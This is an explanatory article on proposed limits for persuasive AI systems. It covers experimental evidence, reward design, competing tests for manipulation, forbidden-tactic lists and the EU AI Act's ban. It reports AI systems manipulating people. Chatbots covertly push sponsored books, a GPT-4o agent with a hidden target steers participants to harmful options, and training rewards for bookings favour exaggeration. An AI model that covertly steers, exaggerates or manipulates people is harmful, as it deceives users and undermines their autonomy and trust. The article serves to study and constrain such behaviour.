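# Constraints on persuasive AI systems: limits on manipulation, exaggeration and fear appeals

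## What persuasive AI systems do and why limits are proposed

Persuasive AI systems are programs built, trained or instructed to change what people believe or do. Most current ones run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it converse in writing on almost any subject. Companies use these systems to sell, political campaigns to win over voters, and health providers to get people to come in for vaccinations. The limits that researchers, lawmakers and developers propose mostly concern how a system persuades: what it may claim and how strongly, how much it may frighten people, and how hard it may push them.

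### Selling, campaigning and promoting health

The effect is easiest to see in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page, with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that listed those titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, an increase that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did. When offered a dollar instead, persuaded readers kept their book about as often as anyone else, so they had apparently come to want it. After they learned which titles the chatbot had been promoting,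 the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points.

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns, including that of the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, had language models text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns load these systems with approved material, and the systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Experiments suggest that such conversations can be persuasive. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking with a chatbot about a petition made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it. The exchange itself seems to add to the effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of UK adults, models moved opinion 41 to 52% further in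 conversation than with a 200-word message.

The health results are more modest. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues ran a trial with 1,297 parents whose children had no record of vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Some parents talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given their main objection, others read government leaflets for as long, and a third group got nothing. The better of two chatbot styles raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations, and the leaflets raised it by 0.53. After 45 days the chatbots' effect had gone, and neither they nor the leaflets changed how many parents reported a vaccination. AI did better in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening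 Intent* (2025), a trial with 915 US adults. AI raised the intention to take a bowel-cancer stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 for materials by experts. However, a chatbot did no better than a single AI-written message, and nobody yet knows how many people later took the test.

Healthcare providers are adopting AI agents before firmer evidence is available. Executives of the US start-up Assort Health say more than 1,000 providers already use its AI agent, whose tasks include flu-shot outreach, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Assort Health rolls out outbound AI agent for personalized patient outreach*.

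### A reward for changed minds

Salvi and colleagues only had to instruct their models, but an operator can also optimise a model by selecting whatever scores best on a chosen measure. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, a program scores what each one achieved, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Automated message testing is a cruder method in which the operator sends several versions of a message, keeps the one that brings in the most sales, and repeats the process.

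Designing chatbots to prolong conversations predates today's systems. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built by Microsoft and designed to increase the number of turns in a session. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. The paper's definition of AI persuasion doesn't require intent, because a system can change beliefs that its makers never meant to affect.

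What the measure counts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a health service asks people this: of 100 adults who would catch flu without the vaccine, how many would the vaccine spare? Let the evidence support an answer of 40 (this figure and those that follow are illustrative). Write *b*₀ for a person's answer before the exchange, *b*₁ for the answer after it, and *e* for what the evidence supports. Two possible rewards are

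- for a changed mind: *b*₁ − *b*₀
- for a well-informed mind: |*b*₀ − *e*| − |*b*₁ − *e*|, the amount by which the person's error shrinks.

If someone's opinion of the vaccine starts at 10 and an accurate account moves it to 40, both rewards are 30. If an exaggerated account moves it to 90 instead, the first reward is 80 and the second is −20. The rewards also differ for someone whose opinion starts too high, at 70. If she is told the truth, the first reward is −30 and the second is 30.

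Operators have an obvious reason to prefer the first kind, because sales, bookings and changed answers are easy to count. The second reward requires somebody to supply *e*, and a question such as "is it worth my afternoon?" may have no such number.

The evidence suggests that listeners do not discount false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted the checkable factual claims in thousands of conversations. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones did, and they also correlated with listeners' sense of having learned a lot. These correlations do not show that any particular falsehood changed a mind, but they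 suggest that audiences do little to correct outcome-only training, which rewards a belief shift or sale whatever the means. The research behind *Levers* also found that more persuasive models were less accurate.

### Six words for influence

People use the vocabulary of influence loosely, and a rule needs it tighter. The messages below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | A flu-vaccination message |
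|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influencing beliefs or actions through reasons and appeals that the person can inspect and reject | "The vaccine lowers your risk of serious illness this winter. Here is the evidence, and the booking page if you want it." |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning; accounts differ on the exact test | "You told us you still feel guilty about your father's last winter. Don't carry that twice. Book now." |
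| Deception | Leading someone into a false belief in order to get a result | "Your doctor has read your file and wants you to book." (No doctor has.) |
| Coercion | Forcing a choice with a threat, or with an incentive the person cannot realistically resist | "Book by Friday or we will cancel your other appointments." |
| Exaggeration | Stating a claim more strongly than its evidence supports | "Have the vaccine and you will not get flu." |
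| Fear appeal | A message that tries to move people by presenting a threat to them | "Flu can put healthy adults in hospital. The vaccine lowers that risk, and you can book it here." |

The categories overlap. An exaggeration is also a deception when the sender knows it is overstated, and a fear appeal can be honest, as the one in the table is. That example's second sentence gives what researchers call efficacy information, which tells the person what they can do about the threat and that doing it works.

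Authors also differ on whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a form of manipulation. The table follows the narrower usage of Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher on the social effects of AI, whose *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) contrasts persuasion by reasons with manipulation by deceit. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

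### The flu assistant

The proposed limits are easier to judge with a hypothetical example. A public health service runs an assistant that texts adults who are eligible for a flu vaccination but have not booked one. In England, people can already use a web page to check whether they need the vaccine and to book, change or cancel an appointment (NHS, *Book, change or cancel a flu vaccination appointment*, 2024). The assistant answers questions, responds to objections and links to a page like this. Some of the adults have forgotten to book, while others are afraid of needles or have thought about it and decided against the vaccine.

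The service plans to train the assistant on two results, the bookings it obtains and the belief shift, meaning the change in a person's stated belief from before to after the exchange. Neither registers how the assistant got there. Its designers are therefore considering four limits:

1. *No misleading claims.* A misleading claim is a statement, false or true, that leaves a false impression. An accurate count of last winter's hospital admissions can give a healthy thirty-year-old a badly wrong idea of her own odds.
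2. *No exaggeration.* "Lowers your risk" must not drift into "protects you completely" because the second version gets more bookings.
3. *A rule on fear.* The designers might ban any mention of a threat, or allow it only when it is true for this person and comes with efficacy information.
4. *An intensity ceiling.* This is an upper limit on how hard the system may push, by a stated measure such as message count, strength of language or belief shift. Three messages per person per winter would be one (an illustrative figure).

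The limits still matter when the cause is good. The service will contact the same adults again next year, about this vaccine or another, and it needs them to believe what it tells them.

### How much influence is at stake

Researchers disagree about whether AI persuasion matters much outside a laboratory. The case for concern rests on measured effects. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had weeks of notice, paid preparation and prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. But among people the researchers reached again five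 to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Simon accepts that such effects are real but doubts that they carry over to real-world settings. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a saving but hardly a radical change.

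The best test of his view came two months later, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers had 3,160 people use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Much of the difference arose because 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer talk towards economics. But the estimated effect on those the arguments did reach was still only 0.068. Users also rated the stealth version as more biased and were less willing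 to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that their instruction was deliberately restrained and that they did not train the chatbot to persuade, so a determined company might have a larger effect.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no sign of it in real-world use. His strongest evidence is a midterm campaign whose chatbot got an answer from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. His argument from the election results is weaker. Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than their polls, but this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, takes a middle position, placing current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional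 persuader. He notes that results from donations of pennies may not generalize well to larger donations.

Both camps accept that AI is persuasive once a conversation is under way, but they disagree about how often that happens. For illustration, suppose the flu assistant texts 100,000 adults, 1.7% reply, and a conversation makes each of them 19.7 percentage points more likely to act. This would produce about 335 extra bookings, which is a small effect across the population but doesn't reduce the effect on the 1,700 people who replied.

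How easily a system can reach people also depends on its use. A shopper who wants a book starts the conversation herself, and a health service already has people's phone numbers and some claim on their trust. Simon's bottleneck is tightest in politics, which most people would rather not discuss, and it is least reassuring about systems that people consult for their own reasons.

### Specifying, detecting and enforcing a limit

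A limit works only if someone writes it down precisely, notices when the system breaks it, and imposes consequences when it does.

The rule "Do not manipulate" is too vague for an engineer to test. A word search could easily test compliance with "Do not mention death", but that rule would allow the message about the father's last winter and block an honest answer to someone who asks how dangerous flu is.

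People are poor at noticing when a chatbot that is trying to persuade them breaks a rule. When Salvi and colleagues had their chatbot push sponsored books, only 22.3% of readers reported any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when they told it to hide its intent. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that it had lied or made things up. Public complaints will therefore miss most violations, and transcripts are a better place to look for them. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to show up in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions over time and compare the replies. A judge model, a language model that decides whether a message breaks a rule, will probably check the flu assistant's messages, and it will also make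 mistakes.

Disclosing that a chatbot is promoting products may not make it less persuasive. In the bookshop experiment, one group was warned that the chatbot would promote certain titles and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Training raises the same problem. Say the flu assistant gains ten points for a booking and loses two for each exaggeration that the judge model detects (illustrative figures again). If exaggerating once per conversation leads to one extra booking in every four conversations, it adds an average of 2.5 points per conversation and loses at most two, so training will favour it. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty like this, whereas a hard constraint would block the message whatever the booking was worth. But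 the constraint can only block exaggerations that the judge model detects, and each one it misses still adds 2.5 points on average.

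## Deciding which kinds of influence to forbid

A rule against manipulation needs a test for it, and philosophers have proposed several. The tests agree on easy cases such as a forged letter from a doctor, so a hard case tells us more. Suppose the flu assistant texts a man of 61 who has not booked. He replies that hospitals frighten him because his wife died in one. The assistant answers with a true story, which the family agreed to share: another man of his age put off the vaccine, caught flu and spent eleven days in intensive care, unable to speak to his daughters. The man books ten minutes later. (The man and the story are invented.)

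Nothing in the message is false, and a sad story isn't obviously a bad reason to see a nurse. But the assistant told the story knowing the man was already afraid, because he had just said so.

### Four tests for manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues report that for Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write on the ethics of technology, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The story seems open because the man knows that he is texting a health service and that it wants him to book. But he may not know that the program picked the story because he had mentioned his wife. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people can be ignorant of how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or whether a system is involved at all. They doubt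 that there is a general answer to which kind of ignorance matters. The story passes if the service only has to be open about its aim, but fails if the service also has to be open about why it chose this story for this man.

A test based on concealment also seems to miss some open forms of pressure. Readers of the guilt message from the previous section ("Don't carry that twice. Book now.") can see which feeling it works on, and it may work anyway. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the requirement that manipulation be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how Europe's AI law should define its terms, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that backfires in some cases.

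Robert Noggle and Anne Barnhill instead judge influence by the state of mind it produces. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what would be fitting. Barnhill's definition is similar, but she adds that the resulting lapse is typically not in the person's interest. On this view, whether the influence is manipulative depends on the man's actual risk. If he has a lung disease, a good deal of fear may be fitting. If he is healthy, the story may leave him thinking that intensive care is a normal result of flu, which is false even though every sentence he read was true. A checker can measure the mistaken belief by comparing his error before and after the exchange, as the reward for a well-informed mind does, but there is no comparable number for how frightened he ought to be.

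The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. A story can start someone deliberating, even though it is not an argument. The man might ask how often this happens and whether the vaccine would have prevented it. The assistant engages his judgement if it adds the risk for men like him and suggests he think it over, but probably not if it adds "two slots left today, reply now".

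The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give most smokers no new information but don't clearly seem manipulative. Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined manipulation by language models partly in terms of bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states but, according to Carroll and colleagues, conceded that their definition might cover a harmless story that plays on emotions. El-Sayed and colleagues add the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses someone's reasoning and influence that counters it by stirring an emotion the person is well aware of. If the man had already considered the vaccine and declined it, telling him the story would be an attempt to counter his reasoning.

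Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation could draw on, rather than offering a single test of their own. They have in mind systems that learn to manipulate without anyone asking them to.

- *Incentive.* A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. To find one, an analyst can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. For the flu assistant, one such path runs from message to fear to booking to reward.
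- *Intent.* The system acts on the incentive systematically, as if it were planning, and not by chance. One possible check is to change the effects of its actions. If stories stopped producing bookings and the assistant then stopped telling them, it had been telling them for the bookings.
- *Covertness.* The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm.* The person would have been better off overall without the message.

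The story meets the first condition, incentive, and perhaps the second, intent. It only partly meets the third, covertness, and probably fails the fourth, harm, since the man is likely to be better off vaccinated. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They regard an incentive as neither necessary nor sufficient, because a system may manipulate without one, by accident or by imitating manipulative text, and may never act on one it has. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. Outside simple settings, judging harm is partly political.

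An operator who adopts one of these tests ends up with a different rule from an operator who adopts another.

| Test | What decides the frightened man's case | A rule for the flu assistant | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether he knows why he got this story | Say what the service wants, and say when a message uses something the person disclosed | The transcript and a record of how the assistant chose the message |
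| Faulty mental states | Whether his beliefs and fear afterwards fit his risk | Leave nobody further from the evidence than they started | His answers before and after, and his actual risk |
| Bypassed deliberation | Whether he gets reasons and time | Send no emotional appeal without the relevant risk, and set no artificial deadline | The transcript, plus the facts about risk and free appointments |
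| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Which of the four the operator requires | Do not reward bookings won by raising fear | The reward, experiments on the model and follow-up of patients |

The deliberation rule is the easiest to check because most of the evidence needed is in the transcript. A system can also easily comply in form only, for example by putting a risk figure in a last line that nobody reads. The faulty-states rule is harder to satisfy that way, but it requires asking people a question before and after each exchange, and many will not answer. If the operator forbids only influence that has all four of Carroll and colleagues' features, the story is allowed, and so is any manipulation that leaves people better off.

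### Harm from the outcome and harm from the process

El-Sayed and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* comes from what the person goes on to do or believe. *Process harm* is damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well. If honest reasons persuade someone to eat more healthily and the new diet turns into an eating disorder, that is outcome harm without process harm. The guilt message would cause process harm even if it got a grieving daughter vaccinated and the only effects on her health were good.

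A rule on outcomes would require the flu assistant to ask about past allergic reactions before encouraging anyone to book a vaccination. A rule on process would forbid the guilt message no matter who receives it. Neither rule can replace the other. For example, an assistant that uses impeccable reasoning to encourage someone who should not have the vaccine to book breaks no rule on process.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of persuasion, partly because AI companies' policies have mostly dealt with outcomes. They also argue that outcomes vary too much between people. For example, counting calories can help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight. Operators can also address a process directly, whereas an outcome has many causes. Finally, they say people agree more that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful. People may agree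 in condemning manipulation, but the four tests above suggest that they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

To make process harm easier to find, they sort the means of AI persuasion into six groups and rank them by risk. Deception and "manipulative strategies" such as threats, guilt, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality) carry the highest risk. Building trust and rapport, seeming human, and arranging the choices on offer rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, since giving people the reasons that matter to them is part of reasoning well with them. They acknowledge that the ordering "is not an exact science".

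The frightened man's case shows why the groups can't be judged one at a time. Choosing a story to suit him is personalisation. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which includes treating isolated incidents as a trend, and they observe that anxious people are easier targets for it. The story stays in the low-risk group if the assistant presents it as one man's bad luck, but moves to the highest-risk group if the assistant presents it as what flu does to men of 61.

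### Rules written as lists of tactics

Categories like these are still rather broad for a yes-or-no check. The alternative is to name each tactic and mark it allowed or forbidden. Wei, Desai and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) to track how a model's tactics change when training rewards it for changing beliefs. They extended an earlier list to 42 strategies, accepting 31 and forbidding 11. The forbidden ones fall into two families.

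- *Distortive* strategies misstate the facts: false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises, and rumours presented as evidence.
- *Coercive* strategies put pressure on the person or the decision: threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, belief coercion (telling people what they must conclude), authority impersonation (speaking as an official who can give them orders), and procedural manipulation (misstating the rules of the decision, such as who has to prove what).

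With a list of forbidden tactics, designers can use the same wording in the model's instructions and the checker's. A judge model can assess a message for each tactic separately. Disagreements also become more specific, since reviewers can debate whether a sentence is a false promise without first agreeing on what manipulation is.

What is allowed then depends entirely on which strategies are listed, and some of Wei and colleagues' choices would surprise a health service. They accept time pressure, creating a sense of scarcity, appeals to guilt, fear and anger, and priming, which they define as often unconscious. The frightened man's story is also allowed, because it combines storytelling with a negative emotional appeal.

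The guilt message about the father's last winter seems to pass as well. The earlier list forbade "exploiting weakness", meaning taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities. Wei and colleagues replaced it with belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation, none of which covers grief.

The definitions are worded for the paper's main experiments, in which the model plays a prosecutor trying to convince a juror in historical London trials. Telling the juror what to decide is improper in that setting, so belief coercion includes stating the decision the listener should reach. Applied literally to the flu assistant, this would forbid "You should have the vaccine", which is ordinary medical advice. Two of the definitions also overlap. The accepted entry for negative emotion and the forbidden entry for threats both mention using "negative consequences" to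 influence someone, so a judge model could classify "flu can put you in hospital" as either.

An operator can fix such entries for its own setting, and Wei and colleagues do not claim their list is complete. A harder problem is that any list of tactics may miss a system whose objective is at fault.

### An agent with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They assigned each person to scenarios about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

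All the agents ran on GPT-4o and could see the participant's personality traits. The neutral agent was instructed to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden target among the harmful options and was told it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to that target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same hidden target and points, plus a catalogue of established psychological tactics.

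| Share of cases in which people moved to a harmful option | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and catalogue of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's abstract. For purchases, its results section gives 28.3% with the neutral agent and 61.4% with the hidden goal, a wider gap. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal made a large difference and the catalogue had no visible additional effect.

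The third agent's most common tactic was pleasure induction, which appeared in 29.8% of its replies about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional problems. Fabricated information appeared in 3.9% and 1.9%, and guilt trips in 2.4% and 5.1%. A checker using Wei and colleagues' forbidden list would have caught the fabrications but allowed most of the pleasure induction.

Participants couldn't be relied on to notice manipulation either. More than 86% of those whose agent had only a hidden goal found it helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent also had the catalogue of named tactics. So the tactics may have made the agent easier to spot without making it more effective.

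The study shows only that giving GPT-4o a list of tactics added little, not that a hidden goal works without tactics. The instructions told both manipulative agents to consider the person's vulnerabilities and pick a strategy, and GPT-4o presumably knew many strategies already. Each of the six groups had about 39 people, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit. On one finer measure, the change in people's ratings, the list seemed to make the agent more effective with purchases and less effective with emotional problems. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost any money.

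Still, the result is a problem for a rule that only forbids certain tactics. The flu service might have an undisclosed arrangement with one pharmacy chain, and the assistant might earn extra reward for bookings there. It could then mention the chain's branches first, describe them warmly and answer questions about other clinics briefly. No single message would break a rule against false information, threats or guilt. The bias would show up only across hundreds of conversations, or in the reward itself.

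A rule about goals would address this directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. The matching rule would let the assistant pursue only objectives that the service has told people about. This is in one respect easier to check for an AI system than for a salesman, because somebody wrote the system's objective down in its instructions or its reward, and an auditor can ask to see it. The check is incomplete, since Carroll and colleagues warn that a model can pick up manipulative habits from its training text without any reward for them. A rule about goals would expose the pharmacy deal, which a list of forbidden tactics would miss, but the list would still be needed to stop the assistant from sending the guilt message.

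### Banning persuasion altogether

Burtell and Woodside doubt that an outright ban on persuasive AI is practicable, though they accept that a successful one would avoid all the dangers they describe. A lawmaker might prefer such a ban because manipulation is so hard to define, but almost anything can persuade. Their example is the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of Thailand. A ban that covered every means of persuasion would include much of AI, and a narrower one would be full of loopholes. They also consider restricting the technology to a few trusted governments and companies, but national rules don't apply abroad, and few countries would accept one another as trusted users.

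Carroll and colleagues reject a related proposal to count all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is meant to change what the pupil believes about maths, and would be useless if it didn't. People also ask to be persuaded when they sign up for coaching or a weight-loss programme.

These objections are much stronger against a law for everyone than against a decision by one operator. The flu service could build an assistant that only answers questions and books appointments. It might give up little by doing so, because in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate about as much as the better chatbot did. A rule that the assistant may "only inform" is hard to define precisely, because somebody still decides which fact comes first. A ban on *rewarding* the assistant for changed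 minds and bookings is much clearer, since an engineer can check whether the reward includes them.

A ban on only certain means of persuasion lies between these positions, and most of the proposals above amount to such a ban. It keeps the benefits of honest persuasion, but deciding which means to forbid is difficult.

### Exemptions for good causes

Vaccination saves lives, so the service's operators may feel entitled to more latitude than a bookseller. Some of the philosophy supports this view. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Noggle, who treats manipulation as wrong in itself but allows that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong. Carroll and colleagues point to organ donation, where changing the default on a form greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Burtell and Woodside mention psychiatrists who lie to stop patients from hurting themselves,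 and find it unclear how to weigh such cases against the usual aim of avoiding falsehoods.

Public opinion might help to settle how far an exemption should go. In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (2014), Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked people how acceptable they found persuasion in a set of moral dilemmas. The persuader was either a human or a machine, and used argument, an appeal to positive or negative emotions, or a lie. People found persuasion mildly acceptable overall, and it made no difference whether a machine was doing it. *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (2016), by the same researchers, reports that people tend to dislike the idea of persuasion by machines, but that this dislike does not predict how they judge a specific case. A service that polls the public on "AI persuasion" may therefore learn little about how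 people would judge the frightened man's story.

The machine's job may matter more than these results suggest. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) asked people in the US about deceptive AI in several occupations and found that their views partly matched their views of humans who deceive in the same roles. Judging a dilemma from outside also differs from learning that one's own health service has lied.

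Stock and colleagues suggest adapting a system's strategy to each person, based on the differences between people. This is attractive because it respects individual views, but a system could also use information about who tolerates lies to choose whom to lie to. Those people may never learn that their answers were used this way.

There are arguments against a good-cause exemption that do not depend on opinion. Operators would judge their own causes, and few campaigners think theirs is a bad one. Optimisation would also widen the exemption. A human nurse might exaggerate once, for one patient, and feel uneasy about it. A system that is rewarded for flu vaccination bookings and allowed to exaggerate "when lives are at stake" will learn to treat every conversation as such a case, because flu does kill some people. The exemption would turn a hard constraint into one that a large enough benefit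 can override.

The person's own request is a better basis for an exemption. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Someone who tells the flu assistant "I always put this off, so keep nagging me" has given it permission to send him more reminders than the usual limit allows, but not to lie to him. The same request from someone else would not permit extra reminders to the man of 61.

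## Finding the limits that law and developers already impose

Some laws already restrict how an AI system may influence people, and the company that supplies the flu service's language model will have its own rules. The European Union has come closest to a general ban on AI manipulation, so suppose for now that the service operates in an EU country.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of practices. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, and point (b) covers taking advantage of vulnerable people. Both took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. The Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) gives the fullest explanation of the wording. This guidance isn't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what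 the Act means, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges.

Point (a) applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
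4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the decision to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, treats this link as a fifth condition and concludes that the threshold is high.

### Technique and intent

A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. An assistant that sends texts has few chances to do this, although the European Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where drawing people's attention to one thing makes them miss another. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A purposefully manipulative technique influences people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting their biases,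 psychological weaknesses or circumstances. The ban covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so the message about the father's last winter could qualify even though the daughter can see exactly how it is meant to influence her.

Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission holds that a system can fall under it because of how it behaves, whatever its makers intended. This includes manipulative techniques the system learned from its training data, a risk for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or from reinforcement learning. An assistant that learned to exaggerate because exaggeration won bookings would fit this description, and the booking service couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had told the assistant to do so.

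According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban as first proposed covered only subliminal techniques, and only when they were intended to change behaviour. Amendments during the negotiations added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to techniques that change behaviour even without that aim.

The European Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. It also says that a model's unintended falsehoods may not count as deception if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But it does not extend this leniency to systems meant for sensitive settings where serious consequences are likely, and the first example it gives is health. A flu assistant that makes up a reassuring claim about side effects is therefore harder to excuse than a general chatbot that does the same.

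### Material distortion and lawful persuasion

A technique is in breach only if it substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed choice. For the European Commission, an informed choice means knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. This last item might matter to the frightened man of 61, who may not have known why the assistant told him that particular story.

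An authority would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the group the system targets. This test comes from EU consumer law, which requires officials to show only that a practice is likely to change decisions, not that it changed a particular one. Averages are less useful when a system writes a different message for each person, so the European Commission also allows authorities to examine the effect on a specific individual.

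An experiment can supply part of the proof. Salvi and colleagues showed that a persuasive chatbot led many readers to books they would not have chosen otherwise. They did not show that it impaired the readers' ability to choose, because good advice also changes decisions.

The European Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but must be open about the system's objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to weigh it for themselves. Consent also counts in the persuader's favour, and the Commission would even accept subliminal techniques in a language-learning program if users freely chose them with full knowledge. It adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, whereas persuasion benefits both.

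Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the European Commission regards personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative". The flu assistant could therefore tell a man with asthma about the risks of flu for people with asthma. Working out from his messages when he was most anxious, and sending the reminder then, would be harder to defend. The Commission gives a similar example of manipulation, in which advertising secretly infers people's emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

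### Significant harm

A system that uses a forbidden technique and distorts somebody's decision can still be legal if the decision isn't likely to cause significant harm. That harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, the European Commission suggests looking at how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up over time and whether it is reversible. Bruises or temporary discomfort would not normally count as significant.

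Two of the European Commission's examples involve chatbots that promote health. The first encourages users to exercise and live well, but exploits individual weaknesses and pushes some users into extreme exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the chatbot breaks the ban, whatever the provider intended. The second uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the long-term benefit outweighs any stress and discomfort users may suffer.

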